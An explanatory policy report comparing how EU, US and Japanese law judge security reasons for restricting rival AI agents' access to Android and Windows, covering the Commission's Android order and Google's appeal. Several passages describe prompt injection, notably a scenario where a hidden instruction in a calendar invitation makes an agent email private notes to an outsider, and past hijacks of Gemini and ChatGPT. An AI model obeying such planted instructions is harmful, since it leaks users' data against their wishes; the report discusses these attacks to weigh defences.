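Apple argued that the April draft reduced protection to consent screens, although few people can keep track of permissions that several apps hold at once. It called the plan a "large-scale security and privacy experiment" on Europeans. The Commission addressed some of Apple's objections in the final order by allowing certification for five features and letting Google suspend a harmful assistant. For the other six features, protection still depends mostly on user consent.

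Apple also complained that Google would have to share its on-device AI models, which cost billions of dollars to develop, with anyone who asked. The final order covers only models that are part of Android, come preinstalled and are already open to other developers. It guarantees that these models will perform as well for rivals as for Google's services. Apple's wider objection about payment still applies, because Google pays to build access that its competitors use free.

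Apple's main legal argument is that Article 6(7) covers only features that a gatekeeper's own services use, and does not oblige the gatekeeper to create new features or support uses it does not pursue itself. The Commission can reply that Google already offers nearly everything on its list, from Magic Cue to Computer Control. Apple's argument is strongest against simultaneous wake words, because Google needs Android to recognise only its own. But if a phone could listen for only one assistant, a rival would again have to replace Gemini as the default to respond to its own wake word.

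Apple also thought that the Commission had moved too fast, drafting rules for an operating system in under three months without seriously involving the EU's data protection and cyber security bodies. The order doesn't prescribe a technical design, so Google could conceivably try Apple's idea of a trusted intermediary agent, but it would have to give ChatGPT access that works as well as Gemini's. Google would have trouble showing that the access was equal if Gemini bypassed the agent.

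### Critics who want tighter limits on Google

Campaigners for stricter competition rules preferred the draft to what followed. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, responded to the consultation by urging the Commission to stand by its proposals, and warned that the Commission was not using the act's full potential. The Commission then postponed the main deadline and added certification.

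Wolters Kluwer objects that the five restricted features are the ones a rival most needs. A rival assistant may be easy to call up and able to hear the user, but it can't act until it has a certificate. If Google writes vague criteria, it can reject or delay a competitor and call the decision caution. The power to suspend assistants raises a similar problem, because Google gathers the evidence itself and the measures don't specify how strong it must be. Google's automated malware scanner has blocked legitimate apps before.

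Google will probably not risk refusing ChatGPT on obviously unfair grounds, because the Commission would notice immediately. An unfair refusal of a small company is less likely to be noticed, and an appeal could use up much of the company's money even if it won. Independent certifiers should help if Google approves enough of them and does not withdraw certificates whenever it disagrees. Requiring Gemini to meet the same criteria should help too, but Google will know before anyone else how its examiners interpret those criteria.

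### Google's court challenge

Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google confirmed appeals at the EU's General Court in September 2026 against both this order and a parallel one on search data. The Commission adopted the search order under Article 6(11) of the act on the same day as the Android order. It requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and chatbots from January 2027. Google argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

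Some reports of the appeal mentioned only the search order, perhaps because Google asked the court to suspend that one immediately. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that requests for immediate suspension are for cases with a risk of serious harm, and that "that's the case in 6(11)", the provision behind the search order. Google's statement did not make the same claim about the Android order.

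This seems inconsistent with the August post, which warned that the Android measures could cause irreparable harm without rigorous safeguards. The timetable may explain the difference. Google has to start sharing search data within months, but it has until August 2027 to open Android and is still writing the certification terms. It would therefore struggle to persuade a court that the danger from opening Android is urgent. It could still ask for a suspension later.

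An appeal to the General Court does not by itself suspend an EU decision. As of early December, Google still had to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027. The court could easily rule after the features have reached users.

### What a similar order would change on Windows

The order binds only Google, but Article 6(7) also covers Windows, so the Commission could open similar proceedings for Microsoft. Desktop programs already have much of the access that the order requires on Android, so an order for Windows would not need to include it. Rivals would gain most from a rule giving them access to the record of the user's recent activity that Microsoft plans for Copilot.

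On Android, certification is a condition for access that rivals never had, but on Windows it would take away access that agents already have. Microsoft could still cite the Android order as evidence that the Commission considers screen automation risky enough to need vetting. A small company whose agent works on any PC today might then need approval from an examiner that Microsoft chose.

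## Judging a security reason for refusing access

If Microsoft required every agent on Windows to pass an examination, it would argue that the rule protected users, and a small agent maker would reply that it protected Copilot from competition. Both could be right, as both sides were in the dispute over PatchGuard. The laws that might settle such a dispute differ mainly in who has to prove what.

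### What each law asks for

US antitrust law puts most of the burden of proof on the challenger, whether a rival or the government. The challenger must prove that a restriction harms competition and, in a monopolisation case, that the owner has monopoly power. The owner must then show that the restriction has a genuine benefit, such as security. The challenger can still win by proving that a substantially less restrictive rule would achieve the same benefit or, in theory, that the harm outweighs the benefit. Microsoft lost over its browser code because it never specified the benefit, and Epic lost to Apple because it could not describe a workable alternative.

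An agent maker's lawsuit might fail before a court weighs the owner's security reason. US law generally leaves companies free to choose whom they deal with, and the Supreme Court treated the exceptions as narrow in a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network. Microsoft and Apple had to defend restrictions they imposed on PC makers and developers, but an owner that never builds an interface for rivals is much harder to sue.

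European competition law holds the owner to a higher standard. The leading case concerns Android Auto, which shows apps from a driver's phone on the car's screen, using templates that Google supplies for each category of app. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app that finds and reserves charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, at first because it had no template for such apps. It cited security and the resources needed to build a template only later. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court.

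Under older EU case law, a dominant company could usually refuse access unless the other company could not do business without it. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union dropped that condition for platforms that their owners built for others to use. On these platforms, refusal can be illegal even if access would only make the other company's app more attractive. The owner can still refuse if it has no suitable template and making one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise it has to build the template within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate fee.

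A challenger needs tangible evidence that the refusal could restrict competition, but does not have to show that the refusal drove anyone out of the market, according to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025). The court held that a refusal can do harm even while the excluded company keeps growing. This matters for agents because owners often point out how many people already use ChatGPT. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that ignoring an access request may itself suggest that the owner has no good reason to refuse.

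Conventus Law reports that when the case returned to Italy, the country's highest administrative court found no real justification for the refusal. JuicePass had missed all of 2020 and the first months of 2021, when sales of electric cars were growing strongly and it could have built its user base. The court told the authority to recalculate the fine, counting only the period up to 5 April 2021, when Google issued the final template.

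It is unclear how the ruling would apply to a feature that an owner builds only for itself. Microsoft made Windows for other companies' programs, but it is making the record of users' recent activity for Copilot. If a court considered the record separately from Windows, the older and stricter condition might apply.

The Digital Markets Act removes that uncertainty for the systems it covers, because it applies to any operating system feature that the owner's own services use, without anyone having to prove harm. Wolters Kluwer quotes the European Commission's view that lawmakers "explicitly rejected" a case-by-case study of competitive effects. The owner must justify any limit as strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the system's integrity, and cannot defend it by arguing that users get a better product overall. The owner also cannot charge for access. Google's challenge to the Android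 order, which Digital Policy Alert lists as Case T-639/26, could show how strictly judges apply the necessity and proportionality test to features for AI agents.

Japan's law on smartphone software is close to the European act but has a wider security exception. The Japan Fair Trade Commission's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software* (2024) explains that Apple and Google may not prevent other companies from using operating system features with the same performance as Apple's and Google's own apps. They can do so for security, privacy or the protection of children, but only if the same aim would be difficult to achieve with a less restrictive measure. The commission can consult other ministries on security, which is useful for a competition regulator with few engineers. It can fine a company 20% of the relevant turnover.

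Japan's July 2025 guidelines accept five reasons for refusing access, which are cyber security, users' information, children's safety, the physical safety of the phone, and crime prevention. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Japan’s Mobile Software Competition Act Grows its Guidelines*, the regulator would not let an owner routinely warn users that rival app stores are unsafe, because the owner could protect them by reviewing the stores instead. Owners must offer rivals comparable functionality, but not the same technical means. Apple could therefore try to defend its idea of a trusted agent in Japan, provided that ChatGPT could do as much through that agent as Siri could do directly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which urged the Ninth Circuit to protect security in the Epic case, welcomed the exception but also wanted owners to remain free to warn users about unvetted apps.

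| Law | What the challenger must show | Security reasons that count | Who must deal with milder alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust law | Harm to competition | Any genuine benefit to buyers | The challenger |
| EU competition law | A dominant company's refusal could harm competition | Security or integrity of the platform | The owner |
| Digital Markets Act | A designated owner withholds a feature that its own services use | Integrity of the system | The owner |
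| Japan's smartphone law | The owner's conduct is highly likely to hinder equal use | Five listed reasons | The owner |

On a personal computer, only the first three can apply, and the Digital Markets Act covers Windows but not macOS.

### Four questions

Evidence that the risk is real should concern the access in dispute and be something that people outside the company can check. Prompt injection easily meets this test, because researchers have demonstrated it against agents from every major company. Apple's 110 cases of malware on the Mac were less useful, because Apple had no iPhone figure to compare them with. Bologa points out that an inquiry must be able to uphold a security objection as well as reject it, which critics of large companies tend to neglect. A security warning can be true even when Google profits from it.

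One test of a security reason is whether the rule reduces the risk. Checking developers' identities deters some criminals but doesn't stop an honest developer's agent from obeying instructions in a malicious email. Refusing access can also push users towards riskier alternatives, so a fair judgment compares the risk of allowing access with the risk of what users do when refused. Chinese phone agents that used accessibility services could see bank card passwords, and many people gave OpenClaw access to their whole computer because no narrower arrangement did what they wanted.

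**Does the rule bind the owner's own agent?** A rule that formally applies to every agent proves little if the owner's own agent, such as Copilot or Siri, would lose nothing under it, just as Microsoft's security products lost nothing under PatchGuard. An owner may have a good reason to treat its own agent differently, but it should have to explain why that agent doesn't pose the same danger.

One test of a security reason is whether a milder rule would work as well. The best evidence is often the owner's own conduct on another product or at a later date. In its filing on the Android draft, Apple also notes that an operating system can keep sensitive parts of the display out of screen capture entirely. Hiding password fields and banking apps from every agent, including Siri, would be milder than refusing rival agents access to the screen.

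The owner should have to answer the first three questions, because it holds the malware data and knows what its own agent can do. For the fourth, it seems fairest for the rival to name an alternative and the owner to show why it would be worse. Epic would then have had to propose a specific alternative, but not to design a complete app distribution system without access to Apple's records.

| Restriction | Real risk? | Did it reduce the risk? | Bound the owner's product? | Milder rule available? |
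|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft binds its browser into Windows, 1996–98 | None shown | No, it made Windows less secure | No | Yes, an option to remove the browser |
| PatchGuard, 2005–08 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but at no cost to Microsoft | Partly: the same ban plus new interfaces |
| Apple removes parental control apps, 2018–19 | Yes | Yes | No, Screen Time did not need the tools | Yes, Apple adopted one in June 2019 |
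| Google reserves deep access to Android mainly for Gemini | Yes | Partly, since Gemini was open to attack too | No | Probably certification, untested until 2027 |
| Microsoft's plan for signed programs on Windows | Yes | Probably, against fake downloads but not hostile emails | Unclear for Copilot | Depends on how the override works |

The threat was real in every case except the browser, so arguing over whether one exists will seldom settle a dispute. PatchGuard was the best justified of the restrictions. Microsoft was right to keep the ban, and the remaining valid complaint was that rivals waited too long for the replacement interfaces.

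Some of these answers are clear only in hindsight. In April 2019 a judge would have had little besides Apple's word that it could not make parental control apps safe, and Apple disproved that claim about five weeks after the *New York Times* report. The table also can't show how often a security reason is a pretext, because it contains only disputed restrictions and owners impose many others that nobody minds.

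### Five ways to let a rival move the meeting

The same questions apply to whole designs. Suppose a user asks a rival company's agent to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, under each of five arrangements that companies or regulators have proposed. In every case, a stranger has sent an invitation for Friday containing hidden instructions to email last week's notes to an outside address, and the user withdraws the agent's calendar permission halfway through the task. Someone also has to book a room in an old program that has no commands an agent can call. The rival's agent can operate the program through the screen, but the operating system owner's agent can't.

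| Design | Malicious invitation | Calendar permission withdrawn | Old booking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| User consent alone | The notes may go out | Access stops, with gaps | Works if the user allows screen control |
| Partners vetted by the owner or device maker | The notes may go out, though careless developers are fewer | Depends on how the maker built the access | Works if the deal covers it |
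| Certification by independent bodies | Less likely, depending on the tests | An examiner has checked that access stops | Works if the certificate covers screen automation |
| Every request goes through the owner's agent | A second model may stop it | Access stops at once | Impossible until the owner builds it |
| Any agent, inside an enforced container | The agent can leak only what it can reach from inside | Access stops at once | Works if the program runs inside |

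Consent fails the invitation test because the user has already agreed to everything the attacker needs. The agent may read and send mail, and no later screen mentions the notes. Ashwini Rao, a security company founder whom Kleidermacher and Liderman quote, argues that agents make consent fatigue far worse because one task involves so many steps. Even a deliberate click can be ambiguous. Bologa cites a researcher who told ChatGPT only to "continue" and found that it had sent emails from their account. Withdrawing consent doesn't always end access. An agent that can still record the screen will see the calendar whenever it is open, and one that signed in directly to the calendar's server keeps its access when the user turns off the operating system's calendar permission.

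Before the order, Android relied on vetted partnerships. Google maintains in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. Vetting a company keeps out thieves and perhaps careless developers, but it doesn't change how a language model responds to text in an invitation. Google presumably trusted its own developers, yet in 2025 researchers took over Gemini through a calendar entry. A phone maker without a good agent of its own might gladly let the booking program control the screen, but a maker that has one might refuse, and the program's developer would have to ask each maker.

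A certifier could run the hostile invitation as a test, but one run would reveal very little. In the prompt injection competition, 0.5% of attacks on the most resistant model succeeded. An agent with that failure rate would pass 100 independent tests 61% of the time, and a certifier would need about 600 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Failing any agent after a single successful attack would be no better, because attacks succeeded against every model in the competition, including Google's. Certifiers would have to set an acceptable failure rate and check what limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Revocation is much easier to test, because a certifier only has to check whether access stops.

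Apple's proposal to send every request through a trusted agent adds a second check. If each model failed independently in 0.5% of attempts, the notes would leak once in 40,000 attempts. The actual rate would be higher, because models share weaknesses and the same hidden text might reach both. The design also makes access easy to revoke, because the rival never has direct access to the calendar, though it keeps any answers it has already received. But a better rival could not use its ability to operate the booking program. It would have to wait for Apple to build the same ability, and Apple would have no competitor on the device pushing it to do so quickly.

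The fifth design would make something like Microsoft's containers compulsory for every agent, including Copilot. This design suits newcomers best because nobody would need to approve the rival first. A deceived agent could still send the notes if they were in the mailbox it was using, unless the system asked the user before the agent's first message to a new address. When the task ended, Windows could delete the container and the copies in it, but not those already sent to a model in a data centre. The booking program would also have to run inside the container, but Microsoft said its first containers would support only non-interactive sessions.

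Containers come closest to passing all three tests because their protection doesn't depend on anyone judging the agent correctly. They are also the easiest design to apply equally, at least for work done on the computer itself. But the most useful agents will need access that a sensible container withholds, such as years of old mail or control of any open program. Requiring certification makes more sense for those agents than for all agents.

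### Who certifies, and who can cut an agent off

In making Google's case for keeping the final say, Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Google and the phone makers have the threat intelligence, the device data and the direct accountability to users, and that a qualification process without strong enforcement by the platform is "mere security theater". They would let outside laboratories assess agents but leave the decisions to Google and the phone makers. They also point out that technical standards are at an early stage. The standard on baseline security for AI models and systems that the European standards body ETSI released in December 2025 doesn't yet address the threats particular to agents, so an independent certifier would have little to measure against. Apple complains that rivals would bear "little responsibility if things go wrong". The CrowdStrike failure supports this complaint,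 since much of the public blamed Microsoft for CrowdStrike's mistake.

Apple adds that companies with different system designs should be free to protect them in different ways. This freedom helps buyers only if they can find out how strictly each owner treats its own agent.

An operating system owner's accountability is a good reason to listen to it, but a poor reason to let it decide alone. The owner gets blamed if it approves a bad agent, but loses little if it rejects a good one and may gain customers for its own agent. Fear of blame and commercial interest therefore both favour refusal. A neutral examiner would also fear blame, but would not profit from refusing access.

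Bologa proposes testing all assistants the same way, including Google's. The results would show which safeguards worked and which failed, and certifiers and the Commission would see the sensitive details. If Gemini and a rival failed equally often, Google could hardly cite that weakness as a reason to refuse access only to the rival. Bologa also wants competition officials to use what the Commission's AI Office learns from the information requests it has sent to more than 30 AI companies.

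The European Commission has not settled on one approach. It says that on the day it let independent bodies certify assistants for Android, it also let Google decide, before sharing search data, whether a particular recipient poses serious security or data protection risks. The difference may be justified because handing over data is harder to reverse than granting access.

The owner has a stronger case for refusing access in an emergency. If attackers take over a popular agent, only the owner can switch off its access on every device within minutes, and nobody would want the owner to wait for a hearing. But a mistaken suspension would stop a rival's agent in the middle of its customers' work, and a small rival might not survive a month without access.

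A sensible compromise would let the owner suspend an agent at once, but only for a few days. The owner would have to give its evidence immediately to the developer and to an outside body, which would decide whether the suspension continued. The Android order is weaker, since Google appoints the body that hears appeals. The order also doesn't seem to include a way to suspend Gemini. When researchers hijacked Gemini in 2025, Google alone decided to keep it running. A flaw severe enough to cut off Claude should also be enough to cut off Gemini, and the outside body should be able to order that.

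Web security offers a precedent for giving a company the final say while letting others check its evidence. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to vouch for websites, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, after finding that it had issued many improperly. Symantec called Google's figures exaggerated, and it could also have called the decision self-serving, because Google had set up its own authority earlier that year. But an outside researcher had found the first bad certificates in publicly searchable logs, and Mozilla, after a public discussion, adopted much the same timetable for Firefox. No such log exists for agents, and the evidence that one has obeyed a hostile email is mostly on users' devices and on the servers of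 the operating system owner and the agent's maker.
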